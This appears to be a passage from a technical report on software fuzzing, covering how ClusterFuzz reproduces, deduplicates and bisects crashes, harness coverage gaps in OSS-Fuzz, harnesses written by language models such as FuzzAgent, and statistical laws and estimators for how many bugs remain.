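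ClusterFuzz first reruns the input that caused the crash. Google's *Glossary* calls a crash reliably reproducible if the program consistently crashes in the same way on the same input. Crashes that depend on thread timing, leftover values in memory or machine load may not recur. ClusterFuzz usually ignores these "flaky" crashes but files a report if one keeps appearing, according to Google's *Fixing a bug*. The guide suggests that developers guess at a fix from the crash trace. ClusterFuzz then closes the report if the crash does not recur for two weeks.

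Even with this filter, Ding and Le Goues classed 13 percent of the bugs as flaky, including 30 percent of timeouts. Developers had left 86 percent of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12 percent of the others. *ARVO* (2024), which rebuilds old versions of software to reproduce OSS-Fuzz's findings, identified 1,519 reports for which even the original program archived by OSS-Fuzz did not crash as recorded. It calls these false positives, which seems too strong for some of them, since a data race can be a real bug and still not recur on a second run.

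ClusterFuzz next minimizes the input, because a short file is easier to debug than a long one. The usual method is to delete part of the file, run the program again, keep the shorter version if the program still crashes, and repeat until nothing more can be removed. However, a shortened file may crash the program because of a different bug. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reduces this risk by allowing only changes that make the program run a subset of the code it ran before. Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz* notes that a typical report includes both the original and the minimized file, so developers can go back to the original if the two produce different results.

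### Counting bugs

A fuzzer may trigger the same bug thousands of times, but developers want only one report. To group crashes by cause, ClusterFuzz and many other tools use the call stack, the list of functions that were in progress when the program crashed. They combine the few most recent entries into a short code called a stack hash and treat crashes with the same hash as one bug.

Klees and colleagues show with a small example why no fixed number of entries works. A function called `format` damages a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. Two other functions, `f` and `g`, both call `format`:

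```
f -> format -> prepare -> output    (crash)
g -> format -> prepare -> output    (crash)
```

The last three entries are the same in both cases, so a hash of three correctly counts one bug. A hash of five includes `f` or `g` and counts two. A hash of two includes only `prepare` and `output`, so if some other function also damaged text before calling `prepare`, the hash would merge two separate bugs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a compromise in which tools compute both a coarse and a fine hash, giving developers two groupings to compare.

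To measure the errors, Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small program that decodes names produced by C++ compilers. They collected 57,142 crashing inputs from repeated runs, then built 812 versions of the program and ran every input on each. They treated two inputs as triggering the same bug if both stopped crashing after the same fix.

| Method of counting | "Bugs" found |
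|---|---|
| Actual fixes | 9 |
| Stack hashes of three entries | 595 |
| AFL's coverage rule | 57,044 |

AFL treats a crash as new if it reaches an edge that no earlier crash reached, or misses an edge that all earlier crashes reached. The total number of "new" crashes somewhat overstates how many duplicates this rule misses, because AFL removed duplicates within each run but not between runs. Stack hashes were much better at grouping duplicates, but one bug still produced 362 different hashes.

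Merging crashes from different bugs is the more dangerous error because it can hide a bug completely. About 16 percent of the stack hashes matched more than one bug, and one rare bug had no hash of its own. A developer who looked at a single crash per hash could have missed it.

The counts come from a single program, but other studies found the same problem elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug in PHP, a language for websites, that sets a pointer to a bad address. The program then crashes in one of several functions, depending on a field in the input. Jiang and colleagues also minimized 254,000 crashing inputs from ten programs and grouped them by comparing the code they ran, which gave 48 groups for 39 bugs. Existing methods gave at least ten times as many groups. *FirmReBugger* (2026) reports that in device firmware, too, the standard methods split single bugs into several groups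 and merge different bugs into one.

Raw crash counts are therefore a poor measure of a fuzzer's success. The number of reports OSS-Fuzz has filed is a better measure because ClusterFuzz removes duplicates first, but it is still not an exact count of bugs.

### Dating the bug and confirming the fix

ClusterFuzz keeps old builds of each program, so it can search for the change that introduced a bug. It runs the crashing input on a build from the middle of the project's history. If that build crashes, the search moves to earlier builds, and if not, it moves to later ones. Each run halves the remaining range, so about ten runs are enough to search 1,000 builds. The search leaves a small set of changes for a developer to inspect. A flaky crash can send the search in the wrong direction, since a single run that happens not to crash rules out the wrong half.

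To confirm a fix, ClusterFuzz runs the input on the latest build once a day. When the crash stops, ClusterFuzz marks the bug as fixed and links to the changes made since the last crashing build. But a crash can also stop because an unrelated change moved objects around in memory or blocked the path that the input took, leaving the mistake in place. *ARVO* describes a buffer overflow whose fix OSS-Fuzz credited to a change that had edited only a README, a documentation file. More seriously, *ARVO* found crashes that still occurred on the latest version of the software even though OSS-Fuzz had recorded them as fixed. Attackers could read about these bugs in public reports while developers believed the bugs were fixed.

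### Differences between languages

C and C++ leave memory checks to tools like AddressSanitizer, while most newer languages build them in. In *Does Programming Language Matter?*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) compared 61,444 OSS-Fuzz bugs from 559 projects in six languages, using only closed reports from projects with at least ten bugs.

| Language | Projects | Bugs | Largest crash category | Reproducible bugs in the median project |
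|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 78 | 5,364 | Resource management, 48.6% | about 85% |
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | Resource management, 50.7% | about 90% |
| Go | 74 | 3,180 | None dominant | about 50% |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | Control flow, 50.2% | about 85% |
| Python | 41 | 769 | Control flow, 79.0% | about 85% |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | Control flow, 47.0% | 98.8% |

"Resource management" includes buffer overflows, but also timeouts and running out of memory, so the figure for C does not mean that half its bugs were memory-safety bugs. "Control flow" includes failed assertions, which are checks that programmers write into their own code, and functions that call themselves until they run out of space. The same mistake can also fall into different categories in different languages. If a programmer wrote `echo` in Go, the bug would still crash the program, but it would not leak the neighboring memory,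 because Go checks the index and stops with an "index out of range" error. That error falls under a third category in the study.

OSS-Fuzz labeled 23.5 percent of bugs as vulnerabilities. The share was similar for C and C++, 46.3 percent for Java, and below 10 percent for Rust, even though Rust projects had a relatively high rate of bugs per build. Nearly all of Java's vulnerabilities were rated medium severity, while about 75 percent of Python's had the highest rating. The severity figures need care because a script assigns the ratings when it files the report, without anyone trying to exploit the bug. Python's percentage is also based on few cases, since its projects had only 769 bugs and a small share of those were vulnerabilities.

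The gap in reproducibility matters more to developers, who can do little with a crash they can't repeat. Go's low figure may be related to Go programs' heavy use of concurrent tasks, whose timing varies from run to run, but Shirai and colleagues did not test this. They caution that the projects also differ in other ways, such as size and maturity, so language may not explain every difference. They also note that Python's 79 percent could mean either that Python programs mostly have control-flow bugs or that current fuzzers are bad at detecting other kinds in Python.

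## OSS-Fuzz and the harnesses that decide what is tested

ClusterFuzz can confirm a crash, shrink the input that caused it and file a bug report without human help, but it only finds crashes in code that a harness calls. Maintainers and outside contributors still write most of OSS-Fuzz's harnesses by hand. A project can therefore be in OSS-Fuzz for years while the fuzzers never run large parts of its code.

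### One project's path through the service

Avahi, which lets computers and printers on a local network find each other, is enrolled in OSS-Fuzz. Someone first had to supply harnesses for its code and a build recipe that tells OSS-Fuzz how to compile the program with the harnesses. Shirai and colleagues describe what happens next in their 2025 study of the service.

By default, OSS-Fuzz downloads and compiles the newest source code at least once a day and logs which version it used. ClusterFuzz fetches the compiled files and a corpus of starting inputs, then begins fuzzing. It keeps the corpus small by removing inputs that add no coverage. When it finds a bug, it files a report automatically. The report stays private until the developers fix the bug or 90 days have passed, which gives them some time to act before attackers can read it. ClusterFuzz checks the fix automatically.

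A companion tool, Fuzz Introspector, publishes a coverage report every day. In the report for May 26, 2025, Avahi's harnesses had run 2,335 of 3,046 lines, or about 77 percent. Developers who don't want to wait for the daily run can use a related tool, CIFuzz, to fuzz each change as it is submitted.

OSS-Fuzz grew quickly. In May 2017, five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported 47 projects and more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By then the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day, up from four trillion a week at launch. Google's project page, *OSS-Fuzz*, gives totals of over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave a looser count of "tens of thousands" of bugs since 2016. OSS-Fuzz has also inspired an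 AI counterpart. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes an Anthropic service that scans enrolled open-source projects for vulnerabilities and sends its findings to the maintainers.

### A million fuzzing sessions

These totals don't show how long after a project joins OSS-Fuzz its bugs are found. To find out, Shirai and colleagues collected 3.95 million build logs from March 2017 to January 2025, along with the service's coverage and bug reports. They kept the 878 projects with at least 365 coverage measurements, which together had about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions. They counted only bugs that developers had fixed, which came to 49,470 reports. For each session number, they calculated the share of projects in which that session exposed a bug.

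| Session | Projects in which it exposed a bug |
|---|---|
| 1st | almost 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

The early peak is mostly a backlog of bugs that were in the code before anyone fuzzed it. The rate then falls, but it was still close to 2 percent after more than 2,000 sessions. About 98 percent of the projects run one session a day, so a rate of 2.19 percent means that fuzzing finds a new bug in an average project on roughly eight days a year.

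New coding mistakes explain much of this steady rate. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhu and Böhme's earlier finding that about 77 percent of new bugs in OSS-Fuzz were regressions, meaning that a recent change to the code had introduced them. The share of regressions rose once the initial burst of bugs was over. After the first few weeks, then, the service mainly catches newly introduced bugs. Chang and colleagues wrote that OSS-Fuzz often caught a regression within hours, before the faulty code was likely to reach many users.

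The coverage data fit this explanation. Shirai and colleagues matched 5,465 bug reports to coverage reports for the same version of the code and compared sessions that found a bug with sessions that did not.

| Change in coverage | Sessions with a bug | Sessions without a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| No change | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Decrease | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Bugs are expected when coverage increases, since the fuzzer has reached code it had not run before. It is odder that bugs also accompany decreases, because a fuzzer that runs less code should find fewer bugs. Shirai and colleagues suggest that large code changes are the cause, because new code lowers the share of lines that the fuzzer reaches and also brings new bugs. The data can't separate the effect of reaching more code from the effect of changing it.

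Whether coverage keeps growing is less clear than the study's headline result suggests. Across all projects, median coverage rose with the number of sessions (rank correlation 0.96), fastest in the first 200. Within single projects, however, the median correlation was 0.006, which is effectively no trend. The gap may arise partly because only long-enrolled projects have 2,000 sessions, and these may have had better harnesses from the start. In Mbed TLS, an encryption library, coverage fell steadily over 2,247 reports because the fuzzer kept running about the same number of lines while the developers added more.

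### What it takes to write a harness

A harness has to turn the fuzzer's bytes into a sensible call to the code under test. For the `echo` function from the first section, this takes only a few lines:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    if (size > 0)
        echo(data[0]);      /* the first byte becomes n */
    return 0;
}
```

Most of the common fuzzers look for a function with this name and call it with each new input. Any first byte above 10 makes `echo` read past the end of its array, so a fuzzer using AddressSanitizer would find the bug almost immediately.

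A harness for a real library may have to create several objects, call functions in the right order, and release the memory afterwards. Lyu and colleagues give an example from zlib, a compression library. Its function `deflate` compresses data and also writes a header if the caller has supplied one. A model-written harness prepared the data correctly and called `deflate`, but never supplied a header, so the code that writes headers never ran. No input could change this, because the bytes from the fuzzer only determined what `deflate` compressed. A report of which functions have run would still list `deflate` as covered.

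Fuzzing often stalls this way. In a study by Gao and colleagues, cited by Shirai and colleagues, harness design caused 61.7 percent of the obstacles that stopped coverage from growing.

Preparing a build recipe also takes work. Lyu and colleagues had four PhD students prepare new libraries for several research tools that write harnesses automatically. Compiling the library, collecting starting inputs and configuring the tool took an average of 5 to 12 hours per library, depending on the tool. Recipes also break. Nourry and colleagues, whom Lyu and colleagues cite, counted 91,240 failures in 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds, but developers fix 80 percent of failures within a day.

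Google has paid for better harnesses since 2017. Chang and colleagues offered projects $1,000 for joining OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 for an "ideal integration", which included coverage above 80 percent. Under more recent rules, as Görz and colleagues describe them, projects earn rewards for passing 50 percent coverage or raising coverage by at least 10 percent. Only about a third of the C and C++ projects they studied had passed 50 percent.

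Even that figure probably overstates coverage. Compilers discard code that nothing calls, so a part of the library that no harness uses may be missing from the total as well as from the covered lines. A project can then score well by fuzzing a small part of its code thoroughly. Individual harnesses score much lower on another measure, the share of the code they could reach in principle that they have actually run. At the end of July 2025, 1,665 of the 1,957 harnesses that Fuzz Introspector had analyzed were below 30 percent. Fuzz Introspector estimates the reachable code without running it and can overestimate it, so the true percentage may be higher for some of those harnesses.

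### Three projects with bugs that fuzzing missed

A researcher at GitHub Security Lab looked for vulnerabilities in well-known projects that had been in OSS-Fuzz for years. GitHub's account describes three of these projects, each with a different gap in its harnesses or build.

GStreamer handles audio and video on many Linux desktops. Ubuntu uses it to play media files and make thumbnails, so a malicious file can reach it as soon as someone opens the folder. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years when a GitHub researcher reported 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024, several of them high-risk. GStreamer had two active harnesses and about 19 percent coverage, whereas OpenSSL had 139 harnesses and the compression library bzip2 had 93 percent coverage. The researcher blames the low coverage, though he does not match the 29 vulnerabilities to the lines that had never run. He also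 thinks enrollment in OSS-Fuzz gives developers false confidence. Many are not security experts, and once their project is "being fuzzed" they may regard the job as done, even if the build is failing and no fuzzing is taking place.

Poppler, the library that displays PDF files in Ubuntu's document viewers, looked much better tested, with 16 harnesses and about 60 percent coverage. The gap was in the other libraries that the viewers depend on. Some of them, such as the font library FreeType, were part of Poppler's build but apparently lacked coverage instrumentation, so the fuzzer got no feedback when an input reached new code there. That matters less for FreeType, which OSS-Fuzz also tests separately. DjVuLibre was not in the build. It reads DjVu, an old format for scanned documents that few people still use, but the Evince and Papers viewers include it by default, so it is on millions of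 computers. The researcher found a critical vulnerability in it, and a colleague showed that an attacker could take over a machine if the user opened one malicious file in Evince.

Exiv2 reads and writes the information stored with photos, such as the date and camera settings. GitHub's team helped enroll it in OSS-Fuzz as part of security work that began in 2021, and fuzzing then exposed several vulnerabilities. Other researchers were still reporting new ones in 2025. People who fuzz media formats tend to concentrate on decoding, the code that reads a file, because a malicious file attacks it directly. They had neglected encoding, the code that writes files. A website that converts uploaded pictures runs encoding code on files from strangers, even though that code can look harmless to someone using a photo editor at home.

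One researcher picked these cases because they were instructive, so we can't use them to estimate how common such gaps are. They do show that a project's coverage figure can fail to reveal a gap. GStreamer's 19 percent was an obvious warning, but Poppler's 60 percent gave no sign that DjVuLibre was untested. More computing time would not have helped, because no harness could reach DjVuLibre.

### Harnesses that stop working

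A good harness can also get worse as the project changes around it. Görz and colleagues measured how often this happens in 342 C and C++ projects, using OSS-Fuzz data from October 2016 to October 2024. They followed 9,609 harness versions, each from one update to the next.

On average, coverage fell only slightly when nobody updated the harnesses, and the number of bugs found per changed line of code stayed about the same after an initial burst. Around 5 percent of harnesses lost more than 5 percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. But the study left out harnesses that had stopped building, because counting their coverage as zero would have dominated the results, so the average covers only harnesses that still compiled. About 18 percent of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

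Updating harnesses seems to help projects find bugs. Projects found more bugs, relative to the amount of code changed, in the days after an update. Projects that updated their harnesses more often also found more bugs overall, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Görz and colleagues divided both the updates and the bugs by the number of changed lines, and dividing two quantities by the same number can make them appear related.

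They also examined 322 drops in coverage by hand to find the causes:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The coverage measurement failed or the corpus was very small | 158 |
| The project's code or its harness changed | 71 |
| The report began to include code from other projects | 47 |
| Some of the harnesses no longer compiled | 27 |
| Other or unclear | 19 |

Nearly half the cases were problems with the measurement itself. If the program ran out of memory or time while OSS-Fuzz was measuring coverage, OSS-Fuzz ignored the error and published a partial result as if it were complete. Other drops were harmless. One project had 255 lines of its own, and its coverage fell by 93 percent when the report began to include 42,000 lines from two outside libraries. In 23 of the 71 cases in the second row, the compiler had stopped discarding some unused code, which increased the total amount of code counted.

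The drops in coverage that did weaken fuzzing were easy to miss. Fuzzing of curl, a tool that transfers data over the internet, was largely ineffective for about a year from the end of 2022 because OpenSSL, which some of curl's harnesses needed, had stopped compiling. The other harnesses still worked, so OSS-Fuzz did not report a failed build. According to a 2024 security review that Görz and colleagues cite, curl's developers had not noticed the loss of coverage. In Little CMS, a color management library, coverage fell because a developer simplified the harness. In open62541, which handles messages between industrial machines, a code change made the program stop at a type of message that many saved inputs contained, so the code that came after that point no longer ran.

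High coverage can also hide a failure. Suppose a program checks each file's integrity and rejects every altered copy. If the starting inputs alone run 80 percent of the program, the coverage report looks good even though the fuzzer never gets a new input past the check. Görz and colleagues worked with Google to add corpus size to Fuzz Introspector's reports, along with warnings about missing harnesses, failed measurements and sudden drops in coverage. By the end of July 2025, 38 of 179 projects had at least one warning, though maintainers still have to visit the page to see them.

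### Harnesses written by language models

Google began using language models to write harnesses in 2023. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) breaks the work into five steps: draft the harness, fix the compiler errors, run it briefly and correct obvious mistakes, run it for longer and find the cause of any crashes, and fix the vulnerabilities. In August 2023 the model handled the first two. By November 2024 it could do the first four, although people still reviewed its conclusions about crashes.

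The model receives the source code of the function to test and examples of other code that calls it. If its draft harness fails, it gets the error message and tries again. One draft for the database SQLite crashed immediately because it tried to open an entry in a table that did not exist. The model identified the cause and added a line that created the table first.

These harnesses added more than 370,000 lines of coverage in 272 C and C++ projects. In the project that gained the most, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses also exposed 26 new vulnerabilities. That is few compared with the 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix by then, but all 26 were in projects it was already fuzzing. One, in OpenSSL, was probably two decades old, and Google believes that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it. Another was in cJSON, a library for a common data format, in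 a function that already had a human-written harness. The new harness exposed it by calling the function differently.

FuzzAgent, which Lyu and colleagues presented in 2026, also automates the setup, starting from only a library's source code. Language-model agents write the build recipe, collect starting inputs from related projects, write a harness and run it. Another agent then looks for the largest pieces of code that have not run and works out which calls would reach them. In the zlib example, it traced the problem to the missing header and had the next harness supply one before calling `deflate`.

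The researchers compared FuzzAgent with OSS-Fuzz's existing harnesses and four other model-based systems on 20 libraries. All the model-based systems used the language model DeepSeek V3.2, and every system fuzzed with AFL++. The competitors received OSS-Fuzz's starting inputs, while FuzzAgent had to find its own. The researchers repeated the harness-writing step five times because chance affected it much more than it affected the fuzzing. FuzzAgent's coverage varied by about 10 percent between sets of harnesses, but by only about 1 percent when the researchers fuzzed the same set again.

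FuzzAgent finished all 20 libraries without human help, at an average cost of $3.17 each for the language model. It covered 45 percent more branches than OSS-Fuzz's harnesses did, but the results for single libraries varied widely:

| Library | Branches in the library | Covered by OSS-Fuzz's harnesses | Covered by FuzzAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV (computer vision) | 237,392 | 1,985 | 12,751 |
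| protobuf (data exchange) | 25,498 | 477 | 7,664 |
| libaom (video) | 63,124 | 11,122 | 33,308 |
| curl (data transfer) | 19,980 | 5,126 | 6,699 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 130,338 | 35,983 | 18,227 |
| All 20 libraries | 660,754 | 123,792 | 179,619 |

The gains on OpenCV, protobuf and libaom account for about 70 percent of the overall difference. On OpenSSL, where people had written far more harnesses than for most projects, the human-written harnesses covered almost twice as much as FuzzAgent's. So FuzzAgent helps most where nobody has done the work by hand. Even with FuzzAgent, 73 percent of the branches in the 20 libraries never ran.

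FuzzAgent led the other model-based systems by 73 to 191 percent, but those totals exaggerate its lead because three of the four competitors could not handle some of the libraries and scored nothing on them. On the 15 libraries that every system completed, and with a further day of fuzzing, FuzzAgent led the best competitor by 48 percent. One competitor, ProteusFuzz, beat it on curl. The comparison with OSS-Fuzz is also limited because the human-written harnesses ran for only a day each. They may reach more code in the real service, where ClusterFuzz can build on inputs from earlier runs.

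Lyu and colleagues also tested FuzzAgent with parts removed. Without the agent that analyzes coverage, it covered 18 percent fewer branches. In a separate test, harnesses covered about twice as many branches when the model first identified which objects and earlier calls each function needed.

OSS-Fuzz's harnesses exposed none of the 102 bugs that FuzzAgent found, partly because OSS-Fuzz had already been running those harnesses and developers had fixed many of the bugs they could reach. Seven of the 21 bugs that FuzzAgent found in libaom could also be triggered without a harness, by giving the library's own command-line tools a specially made file or unusual settings.

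When the researchers replaced DeepSeek V3.2 with GLM-5.2, a better language model, and changed nothing else, coverage rose on 19 of the 20 libraries and by 18 percent overall. On OpenSSL it rose from 18,227 branches to 25,879, still about 10,000 fewer than the human-written harnesses covered.

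## Why each new bug costs more than the last

A new harness often exposes a backlog of bugs within weeks, but new discoveries soon become rare unless someone changes the code, the harness or the fuzzer. Böhme and Falk measured how quickly this happens and stated three empirical laws. The first is that finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, so each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines. The second is that finding the same bugs faster takes only proportionally more machines, so twice as many find them in half the time. The third describes how the chance of finding a particular bug grows with the number of machines.

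### Nearly 300 programs

The experiments took more than four CPU years. LibFuzzer ran on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, with four six-hour runs each, and on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities from a Google test suite, with 20 six-hour runs each. AFL ran on six more programs ten times each, mostly for 96 hours. The researchers removed the OSS-Fuzz programs' starting inputs because a fuzzer given those inputs often stopped reaching new code soon after it began.

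The researchers simulated extra machines by rescaling time. For eight machines, they divided every time stamp by eight, so a bug that took 40 minutes on one machine counted as taking five minutes. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and with no overhead. Real machines can't, so each new bug takes more computing power than in the simulation. In a side experiment, using 32 fuzzers that did not share inputs helped coverage-guided fuzzing little more than it helped fuzzing without coverage feedback.

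In eight-minute campaigns on the 25 programs, 32 times as many machines exposed only about four more vulnerabilities. The number of additional vulnerabilities rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. Linear fits accounted for 97 percent of the variation in these vulnerabilities and nearly 99 percent of the variation in how many OSS-Fuzz campaigns ended in a crash. For some of the AFL programs, extra machines helped less than the law predicts. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

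The evidence for the second law is weaker than it appears because the law follows from the assumption of perfect sharing. In the data, 512 machines need less than a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that one machine exposes in 5 hours and 40 minutes, but dividing every time stamp by 512 guarantees that result.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the first law with a hypothetical attacker. Suppose Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs. Google then runs the same fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines, 100 times as many, would then find at most five more in a month. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines as Google would have about a 15 percent chance or less of finding even one.

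The 15 percent seems too low. On a logarithmic scale, doubling is 15 percent of the way to a hundredfold increase, so if a hundredfold increase finds five bugs, doubling should find 0.75 on average. Even so, the attacker gets very little for 2.5 million extra machines. The example also extrapolates far beyond the data, which covered simulated increases of at most a few thousandfold.

### One bug per power of ten

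A short calculation shows where the exponential cost comes from. Let p_i be the chance that a random input triggers bug number i. The chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected number of bugs found is

```
S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]
```

where the sum runs over all the bugs in the program. Ten times as many machines produce ten times as many inputs in the same time, which replaces n with 10n.

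Now take a program with twelve bugs, one for each power of ten. The first triggers on one input in 10, the second on one in 100, and the last on one in a trillion. The table gives the chance of finding some of them:

| Bug triggers on | After 1 million inputs | After 10 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
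| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| **Expected total, all twelve bugs** | **5.7** | **6.7** | **7.7** |

Each tenfold increase in inputs finds one more bug. At 1,000 runs a second, the first extra bug takes another two and a half hours, the second takes 25 hours, and the third would take more than ten days.

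A single row illustrates the third law and shows why adding machines speeds up rediscovery. The chance of finding one particular bug grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs until it passes 63 percent and starts to level off. Finding a bug that triggers on one input in 10 million takes about 10 million inputs, and ten machines produce them in a tenth of the time.

The exponential growth in inputs needed for each new bug depends on how widely the bugs' probabilities are spread. If each of the twelve bugs triggered on one input in a million, the fuzzer would find about one of them in 100,000 inputs, between seven and eight in a million, and practically all of them in 10 million. Böhme and Falk simulated 1,000 bugs with widely spread probabilities and got a nearly straight line, like the one in their data. They infer from this resemblance that real bugs' probabilities are spread the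 same way, so the formula explains their measurements but is not separate evidence for the law. The formula also assumes that each p_i stays fixed, which is true of a fuzzer without coverage feedback but not of libFuzzer and AFL, which change their search as they go.

### Estimating what remains

Nobody knows the p_i of a bug that nobody has found, so a tester can't use the formula to decide when to stop. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a solution from ecology. Biologists who collect insects in a rainforest can use the number of species they have seen only once or twice to estimate how many they have missed. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. AFL counts runs with the same edges and similar edge counts as one path.

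The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next input will take a new path:

```
chance of a new path = paths seen exactly once / inputs so far
```

This is because an input would have been a discovery, relative to the rest of the sample, if no other input took the same path. The number of such inputs equals the number of paths seen once.

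Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, for a week. Chao1, a formula from ecology, estimates the total number of paths by adding a²/(2b) to the number found, where a is the number of paths seen exactly once and b is the number seen exactly twice.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
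| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,400 | about 5,200 |

AFL found no crashes. An input that crashed the program would count as a new species, so the Good–Turing figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes. The limit covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the sanitizer can detect. Even a chance of one in 1.3 million per input matters, because AFL was running about 1,500 inputs a second, or 1.3 million in about 14 minutes.

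AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the 12-hour estimate of the total was probably about 1,000 too high, and the 24-hour estimate was too low by almost 200 or more. After a day, Böhme's display showed AFL as having found 98 percent of the paths it could reach, but the true figure was at most 95 percent.

Coverage feedback is one reason for such errors. In the earlier example of a program that checks for `bad!` one byte at a time, a fuzzer starting from `xxxx` has a one in 65,536 chance of guessing two bytes at once to reach `baxx`. Once it has saved `bxxx`, it needs only one more byte, and the chance rises to one in 256. The Good–Turing estimate divides by all the inputs so far, including those from before the fuzzer saved `bxxx`, so it underestimates the current chance of a discovery. Researchers call this adaptive bias. It can also make coverage forecasts too low. Ten minutes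 into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, when AFL had run 70.5 percent of the statements, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimates designed for fuzzers without feedback "systematically and substantially" understate the residual risk for coverage-guided ones. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might need to fuzz for orders of magnitude longer. They proposed new estimates that account for how the probabilities change as fuzzing proceeds.

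A second error, in the opposite direction, arises when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. An input that enters an unexplored part of a program may run 1,000 new blocks at once, and Good–Turing counts each one as a separate rare species. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth run raises the number of blocks seen once from 4 to 1,021. The estimated probability of a discovery is then 1,021 divided by 100, or more than ten, although a probability cannot exceed one. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain a block seen only once, which gives 3 divided by 100.

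On eight real programs, with coverage feedback turned off, the new estimate's median error was one-fifth that of plain Good–Turing. A tester using plain Good–Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much computing time as one using the new estimate. The improvement varied widely between programs. The average error fell from 8.5 to 0.14 times the true value for the database SQLite, but only from 1.6 to 1.1 times for the image library libpng.

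Another proposal is to wait until the number of paths or blocks seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, on the theory that coverage feedback no longer matters much by then. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, this had not happened after a day. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the rule on generated programs in which they know how much code a fuzzer can reach. They have not yet published results.

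Even a good estimate can miss a group of rare bugs. Suppose a program has ten bugs that each trigger on one input in 1,000 and ten more that each trigger on one in 10 billion. After a million inputs, the fuzzer has found the first ten and the curve looks flat, with no sign of the others. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* uses a similar argument to conclude that nobody can predict the final number of bugs, however long the fuzzer has run.

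Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, goes further and argues that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited, based on a theorem that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and a particular program may still have few vulnerabilities or none. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any claim that a search of complex software was complete, but a weaker reason to believe that the search will never end.

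### Rare bugs and creative searchers

In *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, Zhao and Liu (2016) studied 60,000 runs of a fuzzer without coverage feedback on several Linux programs. The runs produced 4,000 crashes from 363 distinct bugs. They modeled the chance of finding each bug with a long-tail distribution, in which a few bugs are easy to find and many are rare.

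They use the model to explain why software makers, friendly researchers and criminals are likely to find different vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has 100 bugs that each trigger on one input in 100 million, and two teams separately try a million inputs each. Each team would find one bug on average, but the chance that both find the same bug is about 1 percent.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used a similar curve to compare fuzzers with people. In their model, the number of vulnerabilities found per week is

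```
R = C / t^α
```

where t is the time in weeks, C is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly the rate falls. Fuzzing experiments gave them an α between 2 and 4. For bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities, α was about 0.4. They also imagined a more creative AI system that starts at the same rate as the people but has an α ten times smaller. With an α of 3 for the fuzzer, their formula gives these results:

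| Searcher | α | Found per week at the start | After 1 year | After 10 years | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer without coverage feedback | 3 | 85.5 | 0.0006 | almost 0 | 43 |
| Bug bounty participants | 0.4 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | about 420 |
| Imagined creative AI | 0.04 | 6 | 5.1 | 4.7 | about 2,500 |

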